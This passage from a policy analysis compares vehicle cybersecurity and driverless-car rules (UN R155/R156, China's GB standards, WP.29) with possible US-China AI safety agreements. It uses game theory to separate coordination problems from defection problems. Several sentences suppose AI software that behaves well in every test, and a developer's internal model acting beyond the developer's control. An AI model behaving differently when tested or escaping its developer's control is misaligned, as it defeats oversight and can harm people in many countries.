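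The authority reads the risk assessment, the design and the test results. It picks remote unlocking for its own test because the manufacturer rated that risk as high. The car rejects the forged commands again, and the authority grants the approval.

Two years later, a researcher discovers that the communications unit still accepts commands in an older format without checking their signatures. No one had tested that format. R155 requires the manufacturer to have a process for picking up such reports and to deal with the flaw "within a reasonable timeframe", but it doesn't specify a number of days.

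The manufacturer writes an update that removes the old format. Under R156, the manufacturer must identify the cars that need the update, check that the update is compatible with their last known hardware and software, and record what it changes. The steering and braking software stays the same, so its identification numbers don't change. But the update affects the car's cybersecurity, so the manufacturer notifies the authority, which can accept the change or ask for more tests.

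Before installing the update, the car must have enough power to complete it. If the installation fails, the car must be able to return to the previous version or enter a safe state. The owner must be able to find out what the update is for and, afterwards, whether it worked. The manufacturer includes the flaw and its repair in its next yearly report.

In this example, the approval process missed the flaw. The rules still helped because they required the manufacturer to watch for problems and, before selling the first car, to build a safe way to fix them.

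### Europe, Japan, China and the United States

The EU made R155 compulsory for new vehicle types in July 2022 and for existing types in July 2024, according to *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, a guide from VCA, the British approval authority. R156 is taking effect more slowly and will cover the last group, vehicles that one company builds on another's unfinished chassis, from July 2029. Japan planned the same two dates as the EU for cybersecurity. Despite the British co-chair, Great Britain began applying R155 to new types only in June 2026, according to *UN R155 compliance* by the car-security company VicOne.

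China wrote its own standards, GB 44495-2024 for cybersecurity and GB 44496-2024 for software updates, and both took effect on 1 January 2026. China's subcommittee for connected-vehicle standards reports in its *Drafting Notes on Technical Requirements for Vehicle Cybersecurity* (2022) that work began in November 2019 on a voluntary cybersecurity standard. In 2021 the government decided to make it mandatory, and the drafters compared their text with R155 and reorganised it. They decided to give weight to consistency with the UN rule, though the subcommittee insists that China developed the standard independently.

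In 2022 the subcommittee tested the draft with twelve manufacturers, including Mercedes-Benz and BMW, and six Chinese test organisations. Of 80 planned tests, 54 worked, 17 needed changes, and nine were not tried. Some foreign companies and joint ventures kept documents abroad and could not produce them for the auditors, or produced them in languages the auditors could not review. Foreign engineering teams also did not give their Chinese colleagues the full risk assessments. The final standard requires manufacturers to submit their documents in Chinese.

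The United States has relied on advice. NHTSA first published cybersecurity best practices for carmakers in 2016 and revised them in 2022. It recommends many of the activities that R155 requires, such as assessing risks, watching for new flaws and planning a response, but carmakers don't need a certificate showing that they do any of this. NHTSA can still act once a flaw endangers people. In 2015, Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles after two researchers took control of a moving Jeep over the internet. The American authorities would probably also learn of the flaw in remote unlocking after the cars were on sale.

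### Where the Chinese text is more exact

Like R155, China's *Technical requirements for vehicle cybersecurity* (State Administration for Market Regulation, 2024) requires a management system for the company and sets requirements for the car. This standard and its companion, *General technical requirements for software update of vehicles* (State Administration for Market Regulation, 2024), specify details that the UN drafters left to manufacturers and authorities.

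| | UN Regulations | Chinese standards |
|---|---|---|
| Remote commands | Apply security controls | Verify each command, block unauthorised ones, and keep a log for at least six months |
| Known security flaws | Deal with them in a reasonable time | Systems with external connections may have no serious flaw still unhandled six months after an approved database published it |
| Wireless updates | The user must be able to learn about the update beforehand | The user must confirm the update, and the doors must open from inside while it runs |

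The Chinese standards also specify how to test each requirement. For remote commands, the tester forges or alters a command, sends it and checks whether the car carries it out. For known flaws, the tester scans the car's connected systems and compares the results with the list of published flaws. Two laboratories that follow these instructions should usually reach the same result, which is less certain for two authorities judging whether protection is "proportionate" under R155.

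However, a company can meet the exact requirement and do nothing more. A log that goes back six months satisfies the Chinese rule even if nobody reads it. The Chinese drafters saw this problem, and the standard still requires a risk assessment and further measures wherever the listed ones fall short. The two systems are therefore closer than they appear in the table. Both also draw on ISO/SAE 21434, an international engineering standard for vehicle cybersecurity. The British authority says R155 corresponds closely to it, and the Chinese drafters name it as a basis for judging a company's management system.

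But neither side has to accept the other's certificates. *Cyber Security Approval Criteria* (2024) notes that an R155 approval is recognized among the parties to the 1958 Agreement, and China is not one of them. IGARR's *China* (2025) reports that in November 2025 China added GB 44495 to its compulsory certification scheme, which uses government-designated certification bodies and laboratories. A European manufacturer can presumably reuse much of its risk assessment in China but must still obtain Chinese certification. A Chinese manufacturer selling in Europe needs an R155 approval, just as it needs an E-mark for a headlamp. SESEC's *New Mandatory Standards for Vehicle Cybersecurity*, from a European standards office in China, warns European manufacturers to expect technical differences despite the UN influence.

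### What the rules have changed

So far, the rules have most clearly affected which cars manufacturers sell. Porsche stopped selling the petrol Macan and most versions of the 718 sports car in the EU in 2024 because their older electronics did not meet the cybersecurity rules. It continued to sell both elsewhere. Porsche evidently judged that redesigning the electronics would cost more than the remaining European sales were worth. Complying probably costs much less for a new model, because engineers can plan for the rules from the start.

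All twelve manufacturers in the Chinese trial had set up the framework of a cybersecurity management system by 2022, before any Chinese rule required one. But the auditors found that the written procedures varied a good deal in detail, and some manufacturers did not follow their own. A certificate is therefore good evidence that a company has procedures, but weaker evidence that its engineers use them.

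It is much harder to tell whether attacks have fallen. Manufacturers send their yearly reports to the authority that certified them, and R155 does not require anyone to publish the results. Recorded attacks could even rise under the rules, because companies that monitor their cars will notice attacks they used to miss. A fair evaluation would have to compare similar cars from before and after the rules, and count successful attacks rather than attempts.

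### Outside attackers and untrusted manufacturers

The annex to R155 lists a wide range of possible attackers, but not the manufacturer itself. The list includes thieves, hackers, employees who abuse their access to a server, and suppliers whose parts someone has "engineered to enable an attack".

The procedure depends on the manufacturer's good faith. The manufacturer writes the risk assessment, chooses the protections, signs a declaration that its processes are in place, and reports on its own performance. The authority checks this work, but it relies on the manufacturer to identify the risks.

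Suppose the manufacturer of the car with the unlocking app decides to immobilise 100,000 cars abroad, or its government orders it to. Its server sends a properly signed command, which immobilises every car. The protections work as the authority approved them, because they are meant to ensure that the command comes from the manufacturer. Similarly, R156 protects cars against software updates that an outsider has forged or altered, but a harmful update from the manufacturer would carry a valid signature.

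The rules make some kinds of dishonesty harder. An inspector could detect an undeclared change to the steering software by comparing the car's software with the register. Authorities can also audit the manufacturer and withdraw its certificate if they catch it lying. But the comparison shows only that the declared version is installed, and doesn't show what all of its code does. Withdrawing the certificate also wouldn't get a disabled car running again.

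Manufacturers have deceived authorities before. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and cut pollution while the test lasted. Regulators eventually caught the company by measuring exhaust emissions on the road. A hidden remote command would be harder to catch, since it might do nothing until someone used it.

A government that fears outside hackers can therefore rely on R155 to a fair degree. A government that distrusts the manufacturer, or the state that has power over the manufacturer, needs other measures, such as the bans that several governments have imposed on each other's vehicles or software. R155 does not prevent such measures, because it states that it does not affect national laws on who may access a vehicle, its data and its functions.

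China considered one such measure in the 2022 draft of its cybersecurity standard, which would have barred cars from sending data directly abroad. The drafters explained that a manufacturer might otherwise build in a channel for large numbers of cars to send data out of the country unsupervised. A company could still have sent the data abroad through a cloud service in China. A separate Chinese standard prohibits cars from sending personal information directly abroad unless the user triggers the transfer, according to SESEC's *China Releases General Requirements for Vehicle Data*.

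## Market access as a reason to agree

The countries that agreed on common rules for driverless vehicles also compete to sell each other cars. The simplest explanation for their agreement is that common rules make cars easier to sell. A manufacturer that can design one car for many countries saves money and reaches more buyers, so exporting countries want common rules. Importing countries can demand them because foreign manufacturers have to meet local law before they can sell there.

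People close to the negotiations give a similar explanation. CTV News reports that manufacturers feared other countries would block vehicles developed for one market. François Guichard, GRVA's secretary, said the new rules matter most because they replace fragmented national approaches and give manufacturers regulatory certainty, according to Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026). This explanation fits most of the car trade well but the United States less well, and it covers only some of the rules that people want for frontier AI.

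### Who sells cars to whom

China exports more vehicles than any other country. By the customs count, it exported 8.32 million in 2025, worth $142 billion (Gasgoo, *In 2025, China's Auto Exports Reach 8.324 Million Units*). The Chinese carmakers' association, which counts differently, put the total at just over 7 million (Newsday, 2026). In the first ten months of 2026, the association counted 9.27 million, about half of them electric cars and other "new-energy" vehicles (Global Times, *China's NEV exports hit 606,000 units in October, up 140% year-on-year*, 2026).

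The largest buyers in those ten months were Russia, Brazil, the United Kingdom, Belgium and Mexico, according to Yicai Global's *Russia Reclaims Crown as China's Top Auto Export Market* (2026). Russia, the United Kingdom and Belgium, which are parties to the 1958 Agreement, together imported about 1.75 million Chinese vehicles. China's manufacturers therefore depend heavily on countries that apply UN Regulations.

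The EU exported about 4.5 million cars in 2025 and imported almost 3.6 million, according to Eurometal's *Asia drives global car production growth*. Manufacturers sell more than a third of EU-made cars outside the bloc, and the EU's trade surplus in cars was €76 billion, according to the *Economic and Market Report* (2026) from ACEA, the European carmakers' association. Japan depends on the trade even more. It exported 5.9 million motor vehicles in 2025, which made up 16% of the value of all its exports, according to its Ministry of Finance's *Value of Exports and Imports* (2026). About 1.36 million of those vehicles went to the United States.

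The United States is mainly an importer of vehicles. In 2020, a pandemic year, it exported about 1.4 million new cars and light trucks, roughly as many vehicles as Japan alone shipped to the United States in 2025.

Importers get their bargaining power from the size of their markets. China accounted for 31% of the world's new car registrations in 2025, the United States for 17% and the EU for 14%, according to ACEA. A manufacturer that ignored the rules of all three would lose access to about three-fifths of the world market.

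But common rules do not guarantee sales. A government can accept a car's technical approval and still tax the car heavily, and customers can still prefer another brand. The value of EU car exports to the United States fell by 21% in 2025, which ACEA attributes to new American tariffs. Exports to China fell by 43% as local competitors grew stronger.

### What a separate version costs

Most of the cost of adapting a car to another country's rules is fixed. The manufacturer pays for design, tools, tests and paperwork however many cars it sells. For example, if different lights and brakes cost €30 million to develop, they add €100 to the cost of each car when the manufacturer sells 300,000, but €10,000 when it sells 3,000.

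Small markets therefore have the most to gain from adopting someone else's rules. A country where a model sells 3,000 cars a year may not get the model if it insists on its own headlamp rules. Large markets can insist on their own rules because manufacturers will pay to adapt their cars.

Carmakers seldom publish what a separate version costs them, so most of the evidence is indirect. In 2024 Porsche stopped selling the petrol Macan in the EU rather than redesign it, which shows that even a large market doesn't always justify the expense, at least for an ageing model. The economists Caroline Freund and Sarah Oliver estimated in 2015 that harmonising American and European car rules would raise car trade between the two by roughly a fifth. But the estimate comes from comparing countries inside and outside the 1958 Agreement, which also differ in other ways.

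With a driverless car, the manufacturer must also pay to prove that it is safe. If two countries required safety cases built on different principles, the manufacturer might have to repeat simulations and road tests that took years. Under a common rule, it would still need local evidence, such as how the car handles trams in Munich, but it could reuse the method and much of the data.

### The coordination problem

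Political scientists use simple games to explain when governments keep an agreement like this. In one such game, two countries, X and Y, each choose between standard A and standard B. Both gain if they choose the same one, but A suits X's industry and B suits Y's. In each cell below, the first number is X's payoff and the second is Y's.

| | Y uses A | Y uses B |
|---|---|---|
| **X uses A** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |
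| **X uses B** | 1, 1 | 2, 4 |

Suppose X and Y agree on standard A. Y would have preferred B, but its payoff would drop from 2 to 1 if it switched alone. X has even less reason to switch, since its payoff would drop from 4 to 1. The same reasoning applies if they agree on B. Neither country gains by abandoning a common standard alone, which makes this a coordination problem.

Mismatched standards can be expensive. Mattli and Büthe (2003), in *Setting International Standards*, recall that NASA lost a $125 million Mars spacecraft in 1999 after a contractor worked in English units and the NASA laboratory in metric ones. Either system would have worked if both teams had used it.

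The countries can still argue bitterly about whether to choose A or B. Krasner made this point in 1991 about international communications, such as telephone networks and the radio spectrum. Governments mostly agreed that some common arrangement was better than none, but disagreed about which one. They were choosing a point on the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes where one side can gain only if another loses. In the choice between A and B, (4,2) and (2,4) are both on it. Krasner argued that the relative power of states largely explained which of them got their preferred outcome.

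Mattli and Büthe agree that power matters, but they also argue that some countries have an advantage because their national standards systems happen to fit the international ones well. Firms from those countries can shape a standard early, while others have to react. Mattli and Büthe studied private standards bodies, but something similar seems to have happened with vehicles. WP.29 grew out of a European commission, and its older treaty assumes European-style type approval, so Europe had less adjusting to do than the United States.

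The 2026 rules reduced this disagreement by letting each country decide who checks a manufacturer's evidence. Drafting also started early, when few companies had built products around incompatible national rules and switching was still cheap. China and the United States together had only about 8,000 private robotaxis in 2025, according to International Energy Agency figures reported by CTV News.

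### The defection problem

Now suppose X and Y both want to limit something, such as the number of missiles they build. Each would like to build more while the other keeps to the limit.

| | Y keeps the limit | Y breaks the limit |
|---|---|---|
| **X keeps the limit** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **X breaks the limit** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If Y keeps the limit, X gets 3 by keeping it too and 4 by breaking it. If Y breaks the limit, X gets 1 by keeping it and 2 by breaking it. X is better off breaking it either way, and so is Y. Both end up with 2, although both would have got 3 if they had kept the limit. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which this account calls a defection problem.

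Stein (1982), in *Coordination and collaboration*, explains that the two games call for different agreements. A coordination agreement is self-enforcing in the strict sense that a country loses something immediately by leaving, whether or not others punish it later. An agreement to stop defection needs a definition of cheating, a way to detect it and a means of making countries comply. Stein contrasts Western Europe's common railway gauge, which needed no inspectors, with the arms control agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union, which had many provisions for checking compliance.

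Another difference is that a government that rejects a common standard usually does so openly, because it wants the others to adopt a different one, whereas a government that breaks an arms limit has every reason to hide it.

Repetition can make restraint worthwhile if each side catches cheating quickly. If the numbers are yearly gains and each country values next year's gain at 80% of this year's, steady restraint is worth 15 in total. If X cheats, it gets 4 a year until Y finds out, then 2 a year because both break the limit for good. Cheating is worth about 14.9 in total if Y finds out after three years, and about 15.9 if it takes four. With these numbers, cheating is better than restraint only if it stays hidden for at least four years.

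Stein doubted that repeated interaction would do much to help states cooperate, because they fear for their survival. If a country expects to lose everything in one bad round, the chance to retaliate in the next will not reassure it.

Both games are much simpler than real negotiations. Mattli and Büthe use the numbers 1 to 4 only to rank outcomes from worst to best, so a 4 isn't necessarily worth twice as much as a 2. They also note that real standard-setting involves many countries and options. They cite the political scientist Duncan Snidal, who found that extra participants harm coordination much less than they harm cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, which is encouraging for a forum with dozens of members.

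### How an importer enforces the rule

Vehicle rules are mostly a coordination problem because an importing state can protect its own roads. Its officials decide which cars people may sell and register. They can buy a car from a showroom and test it, demand records after a crash, and order a recall. If the car fails the test, they can keep it off the market, which hurts the manufacturer far more than the state.

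The importing state doesn't need to trust the exporter's government. If China let a poorly tested robotaxi operate in Wuhan, it would endanger only people there. Germany wouldn't need to inspect the Chinese factory or find out what the Chinese regulator had overlooked, as long as it could examine the robotaxis it imported.

A manufacturer can still gain by cheating, as Volkswagen did on diesel emissions. So even after governments solve the coordination problem of choosing a common rule, each authority has to catch companies that secretly break it. This is manageable with cars, because the authority can inspect the ones on its own territory. It is harder when the danger comes from software that behaves well during every test.

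Mutual recognition weakens this protection a little, although an importer can still act against a product that turns out not to conform. Poorer countries may still benefit, because many of them could not examine a safety case themselves and would otherwise have to admit a car unchecked or refuse it.

Exhaust gases are an exception. Carbon dioxide from a lorry in one country warms all the others, whether or not the lorry is exported. An importer can reject inefficient lorries at its border, but it can't stop its neighbours from driving them. WP.29 can agree on how to measure a vehicle's emissions, which is a coordination problem, but agreeing on how far each country must cut them is much closer to a defection problem.

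### Why the United States stays outside

The United States has not joined the 1958 Agreement, although membership would have let its manufacturers sell cars in dozens of countries with one approval. Access to foreign markets therefore can't be the only consideration.

The coordination game can explain why it hasn't, but only with different payoffs. Americans registered 12.8 million new cars in 2025, so a manufacturer can recover the cost of an American version from domestic sales. Canada, the largest foreign buyer of American vehicles, has safety standards close to the American ones. Having different rules from Europe may therefore be worth 3 to the United States instead of 1, while switching to the UN standard is still worth only 2 because the country would have to rebuild its legal system around official approvals. The United States would then do better by keeping its own rules, even if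 nobody else adopts them. The members of the 1958 Agreement already have access to each other's markets, so they have no strong reason to switch either.

Market access can only partly explain why the United States voted for the 2026 text, because the 1998 Agreement gives American manufacturers no right to sell anywhere. The United States also gave up very little by supporting the text, because the vote did not change American law. Even without mutual recognition, a company that builds its safety case around the global text might save work when it applies for approval abroad.

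### Why China keeps its own standards

China has even less reason to accept foreign approvals. Buyers there registered 24.2 million new cars in 2025, nearly a third of the world total. Foreign manufacturers will adapt to Chinese rules as long as they can make money in that market. Joining the 1958 Agreement would oblige China to open its market further, in return for access its companies already largely have through approvals earned in Europe.

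Chinese standards nevertheless stay fairly close to the UN texts, as they do on cybersecurity. This helps China's carmakers, which exported more than 9 million vehicles in ten months, because their engineers can meet both sets of rules with much the same design. China therefore has a strong interest in the content of UN rules, but much less in recognising other countries' certificates.

This arrangement is worse for European manufacturers. Their exports to China are falling, so they have fewer cars over which to spread the cost of a Chinese version. If the fall continues, some manufacturers may stop making a Chinese version, and the separate standards will then keep out competitors whether or not anyone intended it.

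### Bargaining for acceptance of American standards

The United States has recently tried to get its cars into foreign markets another way, by asking its trading partners to accept cars built to American standards.

In August 2025 the United States and the EU said they intended to recognise each other's car standards. In September an American executive order recorded that Japan was working to accept American-made cars certified to US safety standards without further testing. In November South Korea agreed to remove its limit of 50,000 cars a year for each manufacturer that could enter under American safety rules. The United States agreed to lower its tariffs on cars from all three, which had been 25% or more, to 15%.

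These deals fit a market access explanation, but they don't create a common rule as harmonisation does. The importer keeps its own standard for most cars and accepts a second standard for American ones, because it wants to protect its much larger sales to the United States. This is close to what Krasner would expect, since the side that can do more damage by closing its market gets more of what it wants.

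The United States may not sell many more cars this way. American manufacturers had not been reaching the South Korean limit before South Korea agreed to remove it, which suggests that weak demand was the larger obstacle. The European promise is formally mutual, but American law bans the sale of new cars that do not meet the federal standards, so the United States would have to change its rules to honour its side.

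European road safety groups objected to the deals, saying that American standards do less to protect pedestrians. Negotiating a common technical rule has the advantage that engineers have to discuss whether it protects pedestrians well enough. A trade negotiator can accept a foreign standard in exchange for a lower tariff without anyone settling that question.

### Where American and Chinese AI models are sold

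The United States and China buy few cars from each other, and they openly buy even less frontier AI. OpenAI began blocking access to its programming interface from mainland China in July 2024. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its own ban to companies that are majority-owned from China, wherever they are based. China filters out ChatGPT and other foreign services, and since 2023 it has required many public AI services to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. (Some of these barriers come from security policy, which a later section covers.)

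Chinese models reach other countries more easily than American models reach China. DeepSeek's chatbot became popular in much of the world in early 2025, although Italy's data protection authority ordered it blocked within days. Chinese companies also release many models as open weights, which anyone can download and run. Airbnb's chief executive said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen models for customer service. An American company can run such a model on its own computers without buying anything from the Chinese developer.

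American and Chinese companies therefore compete mainly in third countries, such as Brazil, India, Indonesia and the EU's member states. If market access leads to common AI rules, the pressure will probably come from these countries. The car trade is a precedent, since Chinese manufacturers follow UN Regulations to sell in Europe, not because the United States or China asked them to.

Separate rules can be costly for AI companies too. Brookings' *Strengthening international cooperation on AI*, from about 2021, warned that different national rules could force companies to build different versions of their models, and that the cost would fall hardest on small firms. It also noted that the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers applies only to goods, while many AI standards will apply to services. A government therefore faces weaker legal constraints when it uses an unusual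 technical rule to keep out a foreign chatbot than when it uses one to keep out a foreign headlamp.

But the cost of a separate version depends on what the rule changes. A company can filter out certain answers in one country without changing the model, which is much cheaper than redesigning a car's electronics. It can also switch a feature off based on where users are. Rules about which data a company trains on, or how it tests a model before release, are harder to confine to one country because the company trains the model only once. These are the rules one large market could most plausibly spread to others.

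### The EU AI Act as a condition of sale

The EU's AI Act is the clearest attempt to use market access in this way. It applies to any company that offers an AI model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Since August 2025 it has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models, with stricter ones for models that pose a "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations.

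A provider of such a model must test it, including with deliberate attempts to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce any systemic risks found. The provider must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Like the vehicle rules, these duties mostly require a company to run a process and document it. The European Commission can demand information, evaluate the model and, if necessary, order the company to withdraw it from the EU market. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

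This puts real pressure on a company with many European customers. It may well run the same tests on every model it trains, since releasing a model everywhere after testing it for Europe costs little more than releasing it in Europe alone. The legal scholar Anu Bradford has called this kind of spread of European rules the "Brussels effect".

A company can also stay out of a market. In 2024 Meta decided not to release its new AI models that handle images in the EU, and blamed unpredictable regulation, mainly over data protection. Porsche similarly stopped selling new petrol Macans in the EU, and any danger their old electronics pose on European roads will fade as owners scrap the existing cars. But an AI model can still affect Europeans even if its developer withholds it from Europe.

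Open weights weaken the EU's position further. The Act covers open-weight models, though with lighter duties for many of them. The Commission can order a company to stop offering the files, but it can't recall the copies that people have already downloaded. German officials, by contrast, can find a recalled car through its registration number.

### Harm without a sale

A country can largely protect itself from a dangerous car by banning it, but a ban may not protect it from a dangerous AI model. Someone abroad could use the model to write malicious software and attack a hospital in that country. The attacker doesn't need the hospital to buy the model or the government to approve it, so a rule about conditions of sale wouldn't prevent the attack.

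A developer may use its most capable model only internally, for example to speed up its research, and never sell it. If thieves copied that model, or it acted in ways the developer failed to control, the damage could reach countries where the developer has no customers. The EU Act largely exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so its strongest power, control over market access, applies fairly late.

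This undermines an importer's reason for ignoring what happens in a rival's factories. Germany has more reason to care how a Chinese or American laboratory supervises a model that could help someone make a biological weapon than how carefully Chinese officials supervise robotaxis in Wuhan. Some governments may decide that the danger from such a model is small, but refusing to import it would not make them safe.

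Most uses of AI are still more like cars. If a bank's model refuses loans unfairly, or a medical chatbot gives bad advice, the harm falls mainly on the people who use the product, and their government can set conditions for selling it. Market access can help a good deal with this kind of safety, but it helps least with the catastrophic risks that lead people to propose an agreement between the United States and China.

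### Sorting AI rules into the two games

The term "AI safety rules" covers proposals that belong to different games, and some belong to neither.

| Possible rule | Kind of problem | What would keep countries to it |
|---|---|---|
| A common format for safety test results | Coordination | Regulators and customers abroad can't easily use results in another format |
| A common form for incident reports | Coordination | Reports in another form are hard to compare |
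| A duty to disclose serious incidents to other countries | Mostly defection | Someone outside the company or country has to check |
| A limit on training more capable models | Defection | Monitoring, and a penalty for breaking the limit |
| Protecting one's own models from theft | Neither | Each country wants to do this anyway |

The closest AI equivalent of the vehicle rules is a shared format for reporting tests. If American and Chinese developers used the same format to report how they tested a model, how many attempts they made and which safeguards were switched on, a regulator in Brazil could compare their results. A developer that used its own format would then find its model harder to sell there. The two countries would probably fight over the details, and they would have to leave out some subjects, because Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and American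 companies won't accept that as a measure of safety.

Incident reports combine both problems. Everyone gains from a common form for recording what the model did, what harm followed and how the developer responded. But each country would rather read the others' reports than reveal its own failures, especially if a report could help a rival attack its systems. Two governments could agree on the form in a few months and then disclose little on it. Carmakers face a milder version of this temptation, since R155 requires them to report to an authority that can withdraw their certificates.

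Limits on training are much harder. If one side stops at an agreed level of capability and the other secretly continues, the side that continues may gain a commercial or military lead. It can benefit without exporting the model, so importers have nothing to refuse. Vehicle regulation offers little guidance here, because WP.29 has never had to stop a country from making something for its own use.

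Trade restrictions could still serve as a punishment. In the defection game above, suppose other countries shut their markets to whoever breaks the limit, which lowers the offender's payoff by 2 points. Cheating alone then yields 2 instead of 4, which is less than the 3 from mutual restraint. But the others can impose the penalty only if they detect the cheating. If they detect it with probability *p*, the expected payoff from cheating alone is 4 − 2*p*, so restraint yields more only when *p* is greater than one half. A smaller penalty would require more reliable detection, and a penalty below 1 would not be enough even if detection were certain.

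Some treaty proposals tie trade to compliance in this way, and the car trade shows that losing a market can change what companies do. But the United States and China have already closed much of their own markets to each other's frontier AI models, so neither can threaten the other with a large new loss of access. Third countries would have to impose most of the penalty, giving up some of the best models available, perhaps for years, to punish a breach they might be unable to confirm themselves.

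## Keeping the talks technical

The United States and China sell each other so little frontier AI that market access gives them only a weak reason to agree on AI rules. Vehicle regulators also credit their agreement to the way they work. When GRVA finished the driverless-vehicle texts in May 2026, experts from Canada, China, Japan, the United States, the European Commission and the carmakers' association OICA recalled deliberate efforts to make the work inclusive, geographically balanced and jointly owned, according to GlobalAutoRegs. They also said the result mattered beyond vehicle regulation.

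The record suggests that technical talks are good at keeping hostile governments negotiating, but less good at getting them to accept each other's work. AI adds a further difficulty because some research that makes a model safer also helps a rival build a better one.

### What the delegates discuss and what they leave out

The forum shares leadership among regions, as GRVA decided to do in 2019. According to GlobalAutoRegs, for example, the United Kingdom, the United States and Japan co-chair its task force on vehicle communications, with China as vice-chair. Meetings also move between countries. The 2026 workshops on automated driving met in Shanghai and Bangkok, and the guidance on the new rules will appear in English, French and Russian, according to the same source.

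The drafters try to keep the texts technology-neutral, so that each rule sets out what a vehicle must achieve without naming the equipment. *Формирование позиции делегации РФ на 197-ю сессию Всемирного форума* (2025), a brief for the Russian delegation from the standards committee ТК056, mentions a proposal that stability control should switch itself back on each time the vehicle starts. The proposed wording doesn't depend on a particular technology. Carmakers can comply with a rule like that without buying a competitor's patented part.

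Espionage, the nationality of a manufacturer, and who pays after a crash hardly come up in the talks. None of them is an item on GRVA's agenda for September 2026, set out in UNECE's *Ordre du jour provisoire de la vingt-sixième session* (2026). The agenda does include data protection and permission to access vehicle data, along with topics ranging from brakes on electric trailers to drivers who press the wrong pedal.

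If a driverless car hits a cyclist, the common rules cover what the car must record and what its maker must report. National law determines whether the maker, the owner or an insurer pays, who owns the recording, and whether a foreign company may send it abroad. Governments disagree about all three questions, but they did not have to settle them before voting on the safety text.

However, delegates cannot decide on engineering grounds alone, because their governments give them instructions. Before each session of WP.29, the EU's member governments adopt a formal decision setting the EU's position, according to the Council of the EU. The Russian brief also gives an instruction for each agenda item, though most of these are simply to take note.

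### A dispute over the work plan

GRVA's June 2019 meeting shows how the forum handles a dispute. Delegates disagreed about deadlines and priorities for the new working groups. The chair had brought a single document covering four groups, so that their work would not overlap. Germany had brought separate papers with looser deadlines, and Spain suggested merging the approaches. After the European Commission, Japan and the United States spoke, GRVA agreed to work from a table the secretariat had prepared.

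The delegates then wrote terms of reference during the session. They took one draft, added references to existing standards, as Spain asked, and to existing guidelines, as the United States asked, and used the result as a template. They also agreed to schedule the new group on functional requirements around the meetings of an older group on automated steering, so that the older group could finish its work. According to GlobalAutoRegs, they left the choice of leaders to WP.29, which met later that month.

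Nobody had to lose a vote, but this dispute was fairly easy to settle because a later deadline did not obviously favor German carmakers over Japanese ones.

Delegates can also move an argument out of the binding text and into guidance. While governments were revising the 1958 Agreement, OICA asked for a change to a paragraph they had already frozen, and Russia wanted the text left alone. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the group kept the paragraph and promised to address OICA's concern in a guidance document. OICA withdrew its proposal to avoid delaying the revision. The guidance on driverless vehicles may help in the same way, although some arguments will then come back when an authority has to approve a real car.

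### Functionalism and its critics

The idea that practical cooperation can get around political conflict is older than WP.29. David Mitrany, a Romanian-born political theorist in Britain, set it out in *A Working Peace System* (1943), and the theory is called functionalism. He proposed that governments set up separate international bodies for particular jobs, such as running railways or shipping, rather than begin with a grand political settlement. Each body would have only the powers its job required. Mitrany hoped that as people came to rely on these services, governments would have more to lose from conflict.

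Peter Haas, an American political scientist, later explained why experts in particular might agree. In 1992, he argued that governments facing a complicated problem often don't know what their interests are, so they ask specialists. If the specialists in different countries share beliefs about what causes the problem and what counts as evidence, they will give their governments similar advice. Haas called such a group an epistemic community. His best-known case was pollution in the Mediterranean, where marine scientists helped win over governments, including Algeria's, that had at first seen pollution controls as a threat to their development.

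Vehicle engineers fit this description quite well. They already shared a method, the safety case, which British regulators had required for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster of 1988. A delegate who knew the method from another industry had no reason to see it as a Chinese or American idea.

Mattli and Büthe doubt that technical reasoning alone can explain which standard wins. A standard makes some firms change their products and lets others keep theirs as they are, so some gain more than others even when everyone benefits. They criticize functionalism on the grounds that even entirely sincere experts can be choosing whose industry pays for those changes.

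For instance, suppose one country's carmakers use laser sensors and another's rely on cameras. An engineer proposes that every driverless car must detect a person in dark clothing at 150 metres on an unlit road. The requirement may be sensible, but it may also be much cheaper to meet with lasers. If so, the choice between 150 and 100 metres determines whether the carmakers that use cameras have to redesign their cars.

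Governments have behaved as if they expect winners and losers. They would have little reason to care about proxy votes if experts always reached the same answer, but Russia opposed a draft article that would have let parties to the 1958 Agreement vote by proxy, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Russian Federation position with regard to the draft Revision 3*.

The 2026 rules are therefore a weak test of functionalism. They contain almost no figures, so the drafters could avoid most choices like the one between 100 and 150 metres. Those choices will come up when amendments or guidance add figures, and the working groups' habits will matter more then.

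### China's growing role

China is a vice-chair of GRVA, and it co-chaired the earlier working group on functional requirements. Much of the detail about its influence comes from Chinese state media. François Guichard, GRVA's secretary, called China's role "significant and constructive" in a written interview with Xinhua, the state news agency. *China Shapes First Global Rulebook for Self-Driving Cars* (Wu, 2026), an article for the state-owned outlet Yicai, lists the core sections that the industry ministry says China led: the technical background, the guiding principles and the technical rationale.

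In a Global Technical Regulation, sections like these usually explain and justify the requirements, which are set out separately. Writing these sections gives a drafter some influence, because later readers use them to interpret the rest of the regulation, but it is not the same as writing the requirements.

A functionalist would welcome all this, because it gives China a stake in the text. Cui Dongshu, secretary-general of the China Passenger Car Association, told Yicai that standards developed without China would be difficult to implement there. GRVA is considering holding its May 2027 session in China, which suggests that the other delegations don't think the country is undermining their work.

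Cui's other remarks support the critics. "Before, Europe and the US set the standards, and China executed them", he said, and he expects China's influence to keep growing with its market and its factories. China has also been active early in newer work. For one meeting of WP.29's informal group on AI in vehicles, GlobalAutoRegs lists six Chinese papers on the group's literature review, while Japan supplied a draft framework for the group's main document.

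The two accounts would be easier to tell apart if the driverless-vehicle rules favoured Chinese products. China gave the drafters data from programmes in which roadside equipment communicates with the car. A requirement to use such equipment would have suited Chinese companies, but the rules favour no technology. So far China, like the other five co-chairs, seems to have gained status and early knowledge of the rules without putting others at much of a disadvantage.

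### Membership across the Iron Curtain

Throughout the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union both belonged to UNECE, the commission that hosts WP.29. Hungary and Czechoslovakia joined the 1958 Agreement in 1960, three years before the United Kingdom. The Soviet Union did not join until 1987, although its Lada cars had been on sale in Britain since the 1970s.

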